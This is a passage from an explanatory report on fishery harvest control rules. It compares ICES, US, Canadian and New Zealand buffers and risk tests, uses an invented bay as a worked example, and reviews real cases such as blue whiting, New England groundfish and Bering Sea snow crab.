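As a stock shrinks, the Mid-Atlantic ramp starts earlier and ends later than the ICES one. On its own, it would let boats keep fishing a stock well below the ICES limit. But below 50,000 tonnes, US managers would also need a rebuilding plan, usually with a ten-year deadline.

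The ICES steps have no deadline. If the bay's stock were at 45,000 tonnes and estimates were perfect, it would return to 100,000 tonnes in four years without fishing and in eight years under the ICES steps. Either would meet the US deadline. For a slower-growing fish, a ramp alone might miss that deadline, and US managers would then have to cut fishing further.

Canada's default rule also has a ramp. It reduces fishing as the stock falls from 80 per cent of its maximum-yield size to a limit at 40 per cent. In the bay, those points would be 80,000 and 40,000 tonnes. Winker and colleagues note that Canada also treats the maximum-yield rate as a ceiling, so managers may set a lower rate to allow for uncertainty.

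### Gradual and on-off responses

An on-off rule allows either normal fishing or none. If the bay's managers set a harvest rate of 0.16 when the estimated stock was above 80,000 tonnes and closed the fishery when it was below, a small change in the estimate could cut the catch from 12,800 tonnes to nothing. With a true stock of 80,000 tonnes and unbiased estimates, they would close the fishery about half the time. Under a ramp, an estimate of 75,000 tonnes would still allow a catch of 11,250 tonnes.

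ICES uses a rule closer to on-off for some short-lived fish, whose numbers depend heavily on each year's recruitment. Boats must leave a fixed amount of fish to spawn and may catch only the excess. Because a large stock is usually harder to estimate, ICES often adds a maximum fishing rate, which leaves more fish in the sea when the estimate is high.

An on-off rule rebuilds a depleted stock faster because fishing stops completely, but it relies more on the latest estimate being right.

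### Simulating a whole rule

Scientists test control rules with management strategy evaluation, which applies a rule to a simulated stock over many years. ICES's *Report of the Workshop on Guidelines for Management Strategy Evaluations (WKGMSE)* (2013) divides the simulation into four parts. An operating model simulates the true stock, and an observation model produces an imperfect estimate of it. A decision model applies the control rule to that estimate, and an implementation model converts the permitted catch into the actual catch. The stock then grows, and the cycle repeats.

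Suppose the bay's true stock is 60,000 tonnes, but the simulated assessment puts it at 75,000. The rule allows 11,250 tonnes, and boats take 5 per cent more, about 11,800. The real fishing rate is therefore 0.20, whereas the rule would have set 0.12 with a correct estimate. The stock still grows to 65,000 tonnes, but a few such errors in a row, combined with poor recruitment, could push the stock below the limit.

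Scientists run the simulation many times, each with different random errors and recruitment, and count how often the stock falls below its limit. If the true risk is 5 per cent, 100 runs could easily give an estimate anywhere from 1 to 9 per cent. With 1,000 runs, the range is 4 to 6 per cent.

That precision covers only chance variation between runs, not mistakes in the model. Of 18 management plans that ICES reviewed in 2013, only four had been tested with a full stock assessment in every simulated year. For the others, scientists instead added random error to the simulation's true stock size. They held natural mortality constant for all 18 plans and allowed for boats catching more or less than managers intended for only a few.

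Simulations can also show when cutting fishing would do little good. In tests on North Sea whiting for ICES's *EU-Norway request*, the stock had a 7 to 8 per cent chance of falling below its lowest recorded size after several years of poor recruitment. Reducing the fishing rate by a third or a half barely changed that chance.

### What the 5 per cent counts

ICES usually considers a management plan precautionary if the chance of the stock falling below Blim is no more than 5 per cent. Before 2013, its scientists calculated this chance in three ways: the average chance across years, the chance of falling below Blim at least once, and the highest chance in any single year.

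The workshop report gives an example in which the yearly chance rises to 22 per cent in years 3 and 4, then drops to almost zero.

| Period | Average year | At least once | Worst year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–10 | 6% | 40% | 22% |
| Years 11–20 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Years 1–20 | 3% | 42% | 22% |

Over 20 years, this plan passes a 5 per cent test based on the average but fails the other two. Scientists who look only at the average over a long simulation can miss danger in the early years.

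A steady yearly risk also produces a much larger risk over a decade. If bad years came independently instead of in groups, a yearly risk of 5 per cent would become 40 per cent over ten years. To keep the ten-year risk at 5 per cent, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.5 per cent. In the bay, with a sigma of 0.3, that limit would move the precautionary point from 65,500 to about 86,000 tonnes, above the present trigger.

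The workshop recommended using the worst year. This was close to ICES's existing practice of checking a stock against Bpa every year, and it meant ICES didn't have to withdraw its approval of any existing plans. The report accepted that falling below Blim "is not catastrophic and can be expected on occasions". For stocks likely to fall below it, the report also proposed reducing recruitment in the simulation until the stock reaches Blim, then checking whether the plan brings it back without extra measures.

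A stock that starts below Blim can't pass the worst-year test, so the workshop proposed judging recovery plans by whether the stock has a 95 per cent chance of being above Blim by a chosen year. Some short-lived stocks have more than a 5 per cent risk of being below Blim even without fishing. For these, the workshop suggested that fishing should at most double the natural risk, though it called the factor of two arbitrary.

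According to ICES's *Criteria for defining multi-annual plans as precautionary*, ICES has applied one test for medium- and long-lived stocks and a similar one for short-lived stocks to every plan it has evaluated since 2013. ICES's wording can still be ambiguous. In advice on blue whiting, it described its requirement as a less than 5 per cent probability of being below Blim "over a ten-year period", which could mean any of the three measures.

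ICES also publishes short-term risks alongside its catch advice. In one advice sheet for 2025, ICES listed a catch of 127,318 tonnes as giving a 5 per cent chance of the stock being below Blim in 2026. ICES warned in a footnote that this probability isn't comparable with the long-term probabilities used to set fishing rates.

New Zealand sets different maximum risks for different degrees of harm. In simulations, a rule should have at most a 10 per cent chance of breaching the limit that triggers rebuilding, and at most a 2 per cent chance of breaching the lower limit at which managers consider closing the fishery. By contrast, ICES's single 5 per cent test doesn't measure how far below Blim a stock falls.

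### Tests of the ICES rule

Albertsen and colleagues simulated 68 stocks and found that ICES's rule was the least robust when recruitment didn't behave as scientists had assumed. It gave the lowest long-term catches and the highest risk of falling below the limits. The main causes were high fishing rates combined with low values of Blim. When Blim was below 10 per cent of the unfished stock, the trigger was below 14 per cent, so a stock could lose more than 85 per cent of its unfished biomass before the rule began to cut fishing.

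A rule can do well in one simulation and badly in another because scientists choose how the simulated stock behaves. If the stock follows the same recruitment curve used to set the rule, the simulation checks only whether the rule is consistent with its own assumptions. Giving the stock a different curve tests whether the rule still works when those assumptions are wrong. ICES's rule did badly on this second test, which is closer to managers' real situation.

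Supporters of a new system prepared further simulations of 64 stocks for the follow-up workshop. Lordan and colleagues report that the workshop wanted more work on how they were set up and tested before ICES adopted the simulations' conclusions. Participants also pointed to ICES's existing 5 per cent cap on the maximum-yield rate, and said that the rate from its usual software, EQSIM, is lower than the rate calculated without random variation.

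The workshop's caution was reasonable, since the simulations were meant to justify changing the limits for most of ICES's best-assessed stocks. But the workshop had not shown that the existing rule was safe.

The third workshop, WKNEWREF, found that the choice of trigger made little difference to the results. One possible reason is that a stock fished at a moderate rate seldom falls to its trigger. In the bay, moving the trigger from 80,000 to 65,500 tonnes would change nothing while the stock stayed near 120,000. ICES made no recommendation about the trigger but did recommend including the time lag between advice and management when calculating the maximum-yield rate and Fpa.

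Scientists use a forecast to cover the time between their latest data and the year the advice applies to, but they can't forecast an unexpected run of poor recruitment. If the bay's stock has fallen to 60,000 tonnes while managers still think it is 80,000, they allow a catch of 12,800 tonnes. The real fishing rate is then 0.21, instead of the 0.12 that the ramp sets for a stock of 60,000 tonnes.

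Winker and colleagues tested the effect of such lags on four stocks. They compared the maximum-yield rates from EQSIM, which ignores the lag, with those from a simulation that includes the lag and managers' responses to each new estimate.

| Stock | Assessment model's own rate | EQSIM rate | Rate with lags and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| White anglerfish | 0.194 | 0.198 | 0.179 |
| Black-bellied anglerfish | 0.473 | 0.530 | 0.367 |
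| Pollack | 0.349 | 0.337 | 0.288 |
| Blackspot seabream | 0.099 | 0.110 | 0.099 |

In the fuller simulation, the EQSIM rates gave three of the four stocks, all but the seabream, more than a 5 per cent chance of being below Blim. For three of the four stocks, the EQSIM rate was also higher than the rate from the assessment model, which has no random variation. This contradicts the earlier workshop's reassurance, at least for these stocks.

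EQSIM also required a simpler model of some stocks, for example one that combined males and females, so the lag may not explain every difference. Pollack is the clearest case, because its rate fell by about 15 per cent even though both simulations used the same model structure. Four stocks are too few to show how often ICES's advice fails its own test, but scientists have used EQSIM for about three-quarters of ICES's best-assessed stocks. The new simulation also used only one version of each stock and left out systematic assessment bias, so the real risks could be higher.

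### What buffers cost in lost catch

*Evaluation of Acceptable Biological Catch Harvest Control Rules* (Wilberg, Wiedenmann and colleagues, 2015) tested eight US rules for the Mid-Atlantic council. One had no buffer, three used a fixed P-star of 0.40 with increasingly large assumed errors, three lowered P-star as the stock shrank, and one set the fishing rate at 75 per cent of the maximum. The simulated stocks resembled butterfish, summer flounder and spiny dogfish, which range from fast- to slow-growing. The simulation included a full stock assessment.

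Every rule with a buffer kept the chance of overfishing below 50 per cent, and the more cautious ones often kept it below 30 per cent. The cautious rules also led to larger stocks, steadier catches, and similar or slightly higher long-term catches. Rules that lowered P-star as the stock shrank often gave slightly larger catches than those with a fixed P-star or a fixed 75 per cent rate.

Even when the actual risk of overfishing stays below 50 per cent, it may not match P-star. In *The effects of life history strategy and uncertainty on a probability-based approach*, a thesis that simulated three species, the chance of overfishing exceeded P-star for fish with highly variable recruitment and grew over time. The risk was also less predictable at very low values of P-star, because these depend on the extreme end of the estimated error curve.

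Wilberg and colleagues found that errors in biomass assessments persist, with a correlation between one year's error and the next of typically 0.6 to 0.9. At 0.9, about half of an error remains after six or seven years. An assessment that follows a wrong one is therefore likely to be wrong in the same direction. This weakens the main defence of a high P-star, which is that managers can correct a single year of overfishing.

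Each extra year between collecting data and setting the catch, or between assessments, also reduced the median catch and stock size by 1 to 8 per cent. Poor data roughly doubled the effect. Scientists could avoid much of the loss by using the latest survey before they had full data on the ages of the fish caught.

Buffers still reduce the catch at first. In *Evaluating the impact of buffers to account for scientific uncertainty*, Punt, Siddeek and colleagues (2012) set out a method for measuring this loss, using red king crab in Alaska's Bristol Bay as an example. They simulated buffers of different sizes and compared short- and long-term catches, revenue with later years discounted, and the chances of overfishing and of an overfished stock. Managers can then compare the losses from a larger buffer with the risk it removes.

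Cutting the fishing rate in the bay from 0.20 to 0.16 reduces the catch by only 800 tonnes a year in the long run, but the early losses are larger. If the stock starts at 100,000 tonnes, boats lose about 21,700 tonnes over the first ten years, slightly more than a full year's catch. A boat owner with a loan to repay may care more about the early losses than about the long-run average.

Winker and colleagues estimated that, for their four stocks, fishing at around 60 per cent of the EQSIM rate would reduce the long-term catch by only about 5 per cent and leave the stocks 20 to 80 per cent larger. They therefore argued that ICES should treat the maximum-yield rate as an upper limit instead of a target. However, the loss of catch depends on how a stock grows. In the bay, fishing at 60 per cent of the maximum-yield rate would reduce the long-term catch by 16 per cent.

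Fishing too hard and fishing too lightly can reduce the long-run catch by the same amount but carry very different risks. In the bay, fishing rates of 0.26 and 0.14 both give a long-run catch of 18,200 tonnes a year. The stock settles at 70,000 tonnes at the higher rate, but at 130,000 tonnes at the lower rate, which is much further from its limit.

### Planning with every estimate

Most control rules set the catch from a single estimate of the stock. Memarzadeh and Boettiger (2018), in *Resolving the measurement uncertainty paradox in ecological management*, argued that managers should instead plan using all the stock sizes they consider possible and how likely each one is. They called these probabilities the manager's belief. Each new measurement updates this belief, and a computer then searches for the catches that give the most value over time, taking future measurements into account.

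Their example is a stock measured at 51, 54, 49 and 51 per cent of its unfished size in four successive years, and then at 75 per cent. A rule that leaves 50 per cent in the sea and uses only the latest measurement would allow a catch of 25 per cent of the unfished size. But such a sudden jump is probably partly measurement error. If the stock hadn't really changed and all five measurements were equally reliable, the best estimate would be their average, 56 per cent, and the catch would be about 6 per cent.

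Memarzadeh and Boettiger compared three strategies in 100 simulations of a simple stock. The first took 80 per cent of the maximum-yield rate every year, as a rough version of the US buffer. The second, the on-off strategy, caught everything above the maximum-yield stock size and nothing when the stock was below it. The third planned catches using the manager's belief about the stock. They tested all three with random recruitment and measurement errors of 0, 10 or 15 per cent.

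With perfect measurements, the on-off strategy did as well as the belief-based one. As measurement errors grew, it did worse than the fixed reduction, and many of its simulated stocks died out. A few overestimates in a row were enough to cause very large catches. The fixed reduction was less sensitive to errors, but the average stock still declined. Only the belief-based strategy kept the stock near its most productive size, and it also gave the highest economic value.

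Earlier economic theory had suggested that uncertainty called for no extra caution, or even for larger catches. Memarzadeh and Boettiger traced this result to simplifying assumptions, such as managers knowing exactly how many fish remain after each season. Without those assumptions, more uncertainty usually meant a smaller catch. Overestimating measurement error also did little harm. When they set the belief-based planner to assume 15 per cent error but gave it perfect measurements, it performed almost as well as the best strategy.

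These results don't show that the ICES or Mid-Atlantic rules would fail in the same way. The fixed strategy had no ramp, so boats kept fishing at the same rate however small the stock became. Real stock assessments also use many years of data, so one unusual survey is less likely to change their results too much.

The belief-based planner had advantages that real managers lack. Its model of how the stock grew was exactly right and stayed right, and its measurement errors were independent from year to year. Wilberg and colleagues found that real assessment errors tend to persist. If a planner treated several estimates as independent evidence when they shared the same error, it would become more confident in a wrong answer.

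## Whether stocks stayed above their limits

Records from real fisheries show whether scientific advice was in the right direction, whether fishing stayed below its limit, and whether the stock stayed above its limit. These results often differ, because managers can ignore good advice and a stock can stay large for years under heavy fishing if enough young fish join it.

### Advice scored with hindsight

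Scientists can check old advice because their estimate of a stock in any given year becomes steadier as data accumulate. In 1995 they had only a rough idea of that year's stock, but by 2002 they had seven more years of catches and surveys. Piet and Rice (2004), in *Performance of precautionary reference points in providing management advice on North Sea fish stocks*, used this to score ICES's advice on 17 stocks, including cod, plaice and herring. For each stock in each year (a "stock-year"), they compared the advice given with what the 2002 assessment showed about the stock in that year.

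The advice was right if it called for less fishing on a stock in trouble, or allowed the same or more fishing on one that wasn't. It was a miss if it allowed the same or more fishing on a stock in trouble, and a false alarm if it called for a cut the stock didn't need. Piet and Rice used three ways to judge whether a stock was in trouble.

| Sign of trouble | Stock-years | Right to cut | Right not to cut | Miss | False alarm |
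|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing rate above Fpa | 217 | 45% | 6% | 46% | 4% |
| Biomass below Bpa | 242 | 34% | 29% | 26% | 12% |
| Both reference points | 217 | 35% | 27% | 24% | 14% |

With both reference points, the advice was right in 62 per cent of stock-years, missed trouble in 24 per cent and raised a false alarm in 14 per cent. That is only modestly better than chance. The stock was in trouble in 59 per cent of these stock-years and ICES advised a cut in 49 per cent, so if it had advised cuts equally often but at random, it would have been right about half the time.

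The 24 per cent also depends on a lenient definition of trouble. Only 10 per cent of stock-years were free of trouble when judged on the fishing rate alone, but 41 per cent were when judged on both reference points. A stock can't pass both tests more often than it passes one, so the combined score must count a stock as in trouble only when it failed both. ICES's safe biological limits required a stock to pass both, and by that standard the advice missed trouble in at least 46 per cent of stock-years.

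Managers lowered the catch limit by an average of 18 per cent when the advice correctly called for a cut, but raised it by 11 per cent when the advice missed a stock in trouble.

In almost every year, fewer than 10 per cent of the stocks were within safe biological limits. In the last years of the study, about 40 per cent had a biomass above Bpa, but fewer than 20 per cent had a fishing rate below Fpa. The stocks furthest below Bpa in 2002 had received correct advice most often. Piet and Rice concluded that the quality of advice hardly affected the state of the stock, and suggested that catch limits work poorly where boats catch several species together. But the pattern may partly reflect how easy it is to give correct advice about a stock that is far below Bpa.

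Stocks close to Bpa are harder to judge. If managers steer a stock towards Bpa, it will be below Bpa about half the time, and an independent estimate will be above Bpa about half the time. The stock will therefore be below Bpa while the estimate is above it about a quarter of the time, which is close to the share of misses Piet and Rice found. They recommended keeping stocks well above Bpa, which would reduce both misses and false alarms. In the invented bay, where Bpa is 65,500 tonnes and sigma is 0.3, a stock of 70,000 tonnes has a 41 per cent chance of setting off a false alarm. At 120,000 tonnes, the chance is 2 per cent.

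The study is a weaker test of buffers than its title implies. It goes back to the late 1980s, but ICES first calculated precautionary points in 1998, so scientists gave most of the advice before they had these points. The 2002 assessment may also share errors with the earlier ones, and this method can't detect shared errors.

### The count in the United States

At the end of 2024, 23 of the 372 stocks whose fishing rate NOAA Fisheries could assess (6 per cent) were subject to overfishing, according to its *Status of Stocks 2024*. Of the 263 stocks whose size it could assess, 42 (16 per cent) were overfished. Catches stayed within the annual limit for about 91 per cent of stocks.

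New Hampshire Public Radio's *U.S. Says Number of Overfished Fish Stocks at All-Time Low* (2018) gives the figures from a report published that May. Global Seafood Alliance's *Report highlights successful fisheries management in U.S. waters* covers 2022, and National Fisherman's *NOAA's 2023 Status of Stocks highlights successful management* covers 2023.

| Count | Subject to overfishing | Overfished |
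|---|---|---|
| Report of May 2018 | 30 | 35 |
| 2022 | 24 | 48 |
| 2023 | 21 | 47 |
| 2024 | 23 | 42 |

The number of stocks subject to overfishing has fallen since 2018, even though NOAA now judges 372 stocks, up from 317. The number of overfished stocks rose and then partly fell back. Annual catch limits were already in force throughout these years, so the counts don't show how much the limits improved on earlier management.

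The list can miss overfishing, so having only 6 per cent of stocks on it does not show that US councils, which accept a 40 or 45 per cent chance of overfishing, did much better than planned. For many stocks, NOAA only compares the catch with the estimated overfishing limit (OFL), so any catch within the acceptable biological catch (ABC) passes automatically. If the estimated OFL is twice the true one, boats can overfish the stock heavily without its appearing on the list. For other stocks, NOAA waits for a new assessment, which may take several years.

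Stocks also join or leave the lists for reasons other than a change in the number of fish. In 2024, western Atlantic sailfish joined the overfished list after a new assessment used a more cautious threshold. One of the two stocks that NOAA declared rebuilt in 2022 qualified because of revised reference points.

NOAA manages 522 stocks. It doesn't know whether 150 of them are subject to overfishing, and it doesn't know whether 259 of them are overfished. The overfished share of all 522 could therefore be anywhere from 8 per cent, if none of the unknown stocks are overfished, to 58 per cent, if all of them are. NOAA knows more about the most heavily targeted stocks and can judge the size of 89 per cent of them.

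### European stocks

European stocks of unknown status may include some of the worst cases. Piet and Rice left out stocks that had no assessment or no precautionary points, and warned that some, such as North Sea mackerel, had dropped out of the assessments because they had shrunk so much. ICES also did not regularly assess spurdog or thornback ray, although both had fallen to a fraction of their former numbers. A count limited to assessed stocks can therefore improve when a stock collapses and is no longer assessed.

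The Brussels Times' *EU steps up fisheries aid but key fish stocks dwindle further* (2026) summarises the European Commission's latest monitoring report, *Sustainable fishing in the EU* (2026), published in June. The Commission reported a continuing long-term move towards sustainable fishing, but also said that the number and size of fish stocks were falling in the north-east Atlantic. Important commercial stocks remained under pressure in the Baltic and the western Mediterranean.

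The EU's trend indicators are averages, which can hide failures in individual stocks. PelAC (2025) quotes a warning from STECF, the EU's scientific committee for fisheries, that a small stock counts for as much as a large one in these averages. STECF also pointed out that EU policy aims for the maximum sustainable yield from every stock, not from the average stock.

Changing the assessment model can also move a stock across several reference points at once. Western horse mackerel was below Blim under the old model, so ICES advised zero catch. After a review in 2024, a new model put the stock at around its trigger. Any count comparing the years before and after the review will show a recovery, even if the stock did not grow.

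Managers in Europe often set catches above the scientific advice. *UK has 'ignored science on fish stocks collapse'* (Speare-Cole, 2026) reports an official assessment of 79 catch limits the UK agreed for 2026. Only 31 followed the advice, while 46 exceeded it and two could not be scored. The article also covers an analysis by the Blue Marine Foundation, an ocean charity that campaigns for lower catches. The charity found that the spawning biomass of Celtic Sea cod fell by 98 per cent between 2016 and 2025, and that of Irish Sea plaice by 88 per cent. North Sea haddock increased, as did some stocks of sole and seabass.

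The number of stocks in trouble also depends on how stocks are defined. Scientists now divide North Sea cod into three sub-stocks, and two are below the critical level, according to *Gjev todelt kvoteråd om nordsjøtorsk også i år* (2026) from Norway's marine research institute, Havforskningsinstituttet. North Sea cod could be counted as one stock in trouble, or as two in trouble and one not.

### Blue whiting: too much fishing, plenty of fish

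According to ICES's *Blue whiting in Northeast Atlantic and adjacent waters* (2025), the fishing rate for blue whiting, a small relative of cod, has been above the maximum-yield rate since 2014, but the stock's spawning biomass has been above its trigger since 1997.

The estimated fishing rate for 2025 was 0.675, more than twice the 0.32 that serves as both the maximum-yield rate and Fpa. This was the highest rate on record, enough to take nearly half the fish of the main ages in a year. It was still below the Flim of 0.88, so it was inside the buffer between Fpa and Flim. Spawning biomass in 2025 was 4.5 million tonnes, twice the trigger of 2.25 million and three times the Blim of 1.5 million.

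Two exceptional years of recruitment helped keep the stock large. About 60 billion one-year-old fish joined it in 2021 and 62 billion in 2022, compared with 17 billion in 2025. As those fish were caught or died, spawning biomass fell from 5.7 million tonnes in 2024 to 4.5 million in 2025. The forecast in ICES (2025) implies about 3.6 million for 2026. ICES cut its advised catch for 2026 by 41 per cent, to 851,344 tonnes. A catch of 3.4 million tonnes, about four times the advice, would have brought the stock down to Blim by 2027.

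Blue whiting has a management strategy that ICES considers precautionary, but only if boats keep to the advised catch. The governments that share the stock acknowledged this condition in a record published by the European Commission. They also noted that they should have reviewed the strategy, which dates from 2016, after five years. In 2025 the advised catch was 1.45 million tonnes, and the expected catch was about 1.75 million, or 21 per cent more. The low risk calculated for the strategy is therefore a poor guide to the risk the stock has actually faced.

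In September 2026 the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies sustainable seafood, still called the stock healthy but the catches too high in its statement *Makrele, Altanto-Skandischer Hering und Blauer Wittling unter doppeltem Druck durch Überfischung*. Local.fo's *Rising catch quotas offer potential boon for Faroese pelagic fleet* reports that ICES raised its advice for 2027 by 25 per cent, to 1,064,191 tonnes, the largest yearly rise the strategy allows. Fishnews' *Лимиты путассу и сельди в Атлантике пока не поделили* reports that governments have agreed to follow this total but not how to divide it. Several times before, they have agreed on a total and then set national quotas that added up to more.

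Mackerel had the same problem with quotas as blue whiting, and the stock fared worse. FiskerForum (2025) quotes ICES's finding that catches had exceeded the advice by an average of 39 per cent since 2010 and that the stock was below Blim in 2025. A year later, Havforskningsinstituttet's *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026) put it just above the critical limit. Managers shouldn't assume that a stock will survive years of fishing above the advised rate, as blue whiting did.

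### Do assessments overstate the stock?

All of these counts rely on stock assessments, so if assessments tend to be too optimistic, more stocks are below their limits than the counts show. In *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries*, Edgar and colleagues (2024) compared biomass estimates for 230 fisheries with later estimates for the same years. The original estimates were generally too high for stocks that were overfished, of low value or in warming waters. Some apparent recoveries of overfished stocks also disappeared in later assessments. After allowing for this bias, they calculated that the number of collapsed stocks, meaning those below a tenth of their largest recorded size, was probably 85 per cent higher than currently recognised.

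Comparisons of this kind can make the earlier estimates look too high even if neither set is biased. Researchers who pick out the stocks that look depleted in the latest assessment will tend to pick ones whose latest estimate happens to be too low. Suppose the bay really holds 50,000 tonnes, and two independent assessments each have a sigma of 0.3. When the second estimate is below 40,000 tonnes, the first will typically be over 40 per cent higher than the second. Real assessments of the same stock share much of their data, so the effect should be smaller, but it works in the same direction as the result for overfished stocks. It is less obvious why the effect would produce a link with warming waters.

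Other evidence does show a tendency to overestimate biomass, at least for some stocks. Piet and Rice noted that ICES's assessments more often overestimated recent biomass and underestimated the fishing rate than the reverse, and they linked this to the high number of misses in the mid-1990s. For blue whiting, ICES measures the tendency with Mohn's rho. Scientists remove the most recent years of data one at a time, rerun the model each time, and average the proportional differences between the shortened runs and the full one. Over five years, the shortened runs overestimated spawning biomass by an average of 13 per cent and underestimated the fishing rate by 11 per cent.

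However, the latest assessment isn't necessarily the correct one. Much of the downward revision for blue whiting came from a single survey in 2025, which bad weather had disrupted. When ICES's scientists left out that survey, their estimates of recent biomass rose markedly. Switching to the new model also raised the estimate for western horse mackerel.

A 13 per cent overestimate of biomass matters most for stocks near their limit or trigger. Blue whiting would still be above its trigger, since its estimated biomass is twice that level, but a stock estimated at 1.1 times its Blim would be below it.

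### How much credit buffers deserve

When a stock recovers, it is hard to say how much the buffer contributed. The 2006 US amendment made catch limits compulsory and scientific advice binding, so any improvement since then reflects those changes as well as the buffers. The EU has been shrinking its fishing fleet for years while setting catch limits. Recruitment also varies, and a few good years can look like successful management.

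In the invented bay, the buffer might account for only a small share of the stock's recovery. Suppose boats once took 30 per cent of the stock each year, which would have kept it at about 50,000 tonnes. Strictly enforcing a limit at the maximum rate of 0.20 would let the stock double to 100,000 tonnes. Adding the Pacific council's original buffer for a well-assessed stock, a 4.4 per cent cut, would raise it only to about 104,000 tonnes, and nobody could detect that increase if the stock normally fluctuates by 20 per cent. Cutting the fishing rate by a fifth would add 20,000 tonnes, which would be easier to detect.

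Several things helped Pacific bluefin tuna recover. The stock reached a historic low in 2009, and international commissions then sharply reduced catches of young fish. It recovered a decade ahead of schedule, and NOAA said it had grown much faster than scientists expected. The cuts were probably essential, but they were made in direct response to a depleted stock rather than to leave a margin for uncertainty. The unexpected speed also suggests that the stock did better than scientists would have predicted from the cuts alone.

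Buffers can do little where managers don't follow the advice, as with most of the UK's catch limits for 2026. In the US, where boats mostly stay within their limits, the buffers for well-assessed stocks are often too small for researchers to separate their effects from natural variation and changes in the assessments. The best evidence that buffers themselves reduce risk therefore still comes from simulations, where scientists can change only the buffer. To test this in real fisheries, researchers would need stocks with similar biology and assessments, catches close to the advised amount, and clearly different buffers.

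## Why stocks fell below limits despite buffers

The buffer formulas assume that assessments are as likely to be too low as too high, that the stock keeps growing as it did in the past, that boats catch roughly what scientists advise, and that the limit is set at the right level. Each assumption has failed in at least one fishery, and a larger buffer would have helped in only some of those cases.

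### Assessments that are wrong in the same direction

Sigma describes how widely estimates scatter, so a buffer based on it gives little protection when most of the estimates are too high. If they are 50 per cent too high, a US council that sets its acceptable biological catch at 91 per cent of the estimated overfishing limit allows 137 per cent of the true limit. With the same error, an ICES stock with a limit of 100,000 tonnes that is reported at its precautionary point of 139,000 tonnes really has about 93,000 tonnes and is already below the limit.

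With the usual random error added to the bias, the council's chance of overfishing is 81 per cent instead of the 40 per cent it chose, and the ICES stock's chance of being below its limit is 65 per cent instead of 5 per cent. The council could get back to 40 per cent by cutting the catch to 61 per cent of the estimated overfishing limit. That catch corresponds to a P-star of about 0.08 on the council's scale, which no council would choose unless it already knew about the bias.

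Something like this happened to New England groundfish, a group of 20 stocks of cod, haddock, flounder and other fish that live near the seabed. *Uncertainty in stock assessment estimates for New England groundfish* (Wiedenmann and Jensen, 2018) compared the targets that managers set from 2004 onwards with the latest assessments' estimates for the same years. On average, catches were 29 per cent below target, but harvest rates were 151 per cent above target because there were fewer fish than the assessments used to set the targets had estimated.

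According to Wiedenmann and Jensen (2019), managers had a buffer because they generally set targets at or below 75 per cent of the maximum-yield fishing rate. But assessments had overestimated the biomass in their final year 71 per cent of the time, and by an average of 64 per cent. In the three rounds of assessments used to set most of the targets, the average overestimate was 82 per cent.

A retrospective pattern occurs when successive assessments keep revising past estimates in the same direction. Scientists measure it with Mohn's rho, as ICES does for blue whiting. The usual remedy is to divide the latest estimate by 1 + rho. If rho is 0.25, meaning an average overestimate of 25 per cent, an estimate of 100,000 tonnes becomes 80,000.

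The correction works only if rho predicts the real error, and in New England it didn't. The 2008 assessment of Gulf of Maine cod had a rho of only 0.2, but its estimate turned out to be almost four times too high. Dividing by 1.2 would have left it more than three times too high. For southern New England yellowtail flounder in 2002, rho was 1.02, but the estimate was only 22 per cent too high, and the same correction would have made it about 40 per cent too low. Across all the assessments, neither rho nor the model's margin of error was significantly related to the error later found.

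Frequent assessments didn't solve the problem either. Scientists assessed Georges Bank yellowtail flounder every year, but their estimates of its biomass were on average three times too high, the worst in the group.

Nobody knows why so many New England assessments were too optimistic, but the cause of an older failure is clearer. Before northern cod collapsed off Newfoundland in the early 1990s, scientists relied partly on fishing boats' catch per unit of effort. That figure rose as the stock shrank, so the assessments overestimated how many fish were left. A model that treats such data as representative of the whole stock will repeat the error every year.

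The mistake also cost fishers money. Wiedenmann and Jensen projected nine of the stocks as if managers had achieved their target rates. Catches would have been 45 per cent below actual catches in 2004, about equal to them by 2007, and more than double them by 2014. Over the period, fishers would have earned an extra $126 million, or $40 million excluding Georges Bank haddock.

The latest assessments may also be wrong, so the size of the bias is less certain than its direction. For two stocks, reviewers had rejected the newest assessment as too uncertain, so Wiedenmann and Jensen used the previous one.

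One response is to look for control rules that work even when the assessment is wrong, instead of assuming that the assessment can be fixed. In *Evaluation of Alternative Harvest Control Rules for New England Groundfish*, Mazur, Cadrin and colleagues (2021) simulated rules for these fisheries with deliberately wrong assessments.

### When the sea changes

A buffer on the catch can do little when losses come from something other than fishing, as happened with snow crab in the eastern Bering Sea. *The collapse of eastern Bering Sea snow crab* (Szuwalski et al., 2023) estimated that more than 10 billion crabs had disappeared since 2018, leaving the population at a record low in 2021. The paper linked the loss to a marine heatwave in 2018 and 2019. Crabs need more food in warmer water, and starvation probably played a part. Alaska closed the fishery for the first time in the 2022–23 season and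 reopened it two years later with a small catch limit.

Closing the fishery protected the remaining crabs, but no control rule could have prevented a die-off like this. Crabs were unusually numerous when the water warmed, and catching fewer of them would not have increased their food supply.

Gradual change is more common and easier for managers to respond to. In 10 of the 14 New England stocks that Wiedenmann and Jensen could check, recruitment since 2004 had been lower than before, and in six of them less than half the earlier average. Forecasts that assumed the earlier recruitment produced catch targets that were too high, even where the estimate of the current stock was right. This happened with winter flounder off southern New England, where managers set catch targets too high even though assessments had underestimated the stock.

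Suppose warmer water in the invented bay halves the stock's growth at every size. Fishing at the target rate of 0.16 used to keep the stock at 120,000 tonnes, but would now reduce it to its limit of 40,000 tonnes. The bay's control rule would stop the fall earlier, at about 67,000 tonnes, because it lowers the fishing rate when the stock is below 80,000 tonnes. If managers noticed the change and halved the target rate to 0.08, the stock would return to 120,000 tonnes, though boats would catch half as much as before the warming.

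Reference points that change with conditions are meant to make this kind of adjustment routine. One version compares the stock with the size it would be today if nobody had fished it, given recent recruitment, rather than with a fixed historical figure. The western and central Pacific tuna commission sets its limit at 20 per cent of that unfished size.

If conditions get worse, lowering the fishing rate leaves more fish in the sea, but lowering the limit lets managers accept fewer. Suppose the bay's unfished stock size drops from 200,000 to 100,000 tonnes, and the limit is always 20 per cent of that size. The limit then drops from 40,000 to 20,000 tonnes, and a stock of 30,000 tonnes, which would have closed the fishery under the old limit, now counts as safe.

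If the bay can't support more fish, the lower limit may be right, and the old one would keep boats in port for no benefit. If the change is temporary, or if heavy fishing caused it, the lower limit would let a depleted stock count as acceptable. Scientists often can't tell these cases apart from the data until years later. In Jake Rice's simulations for ICES, stocks stayed at a low level after the limit had moved down, which is a reason to lower the fishing rate quickly and the limit only slowly.

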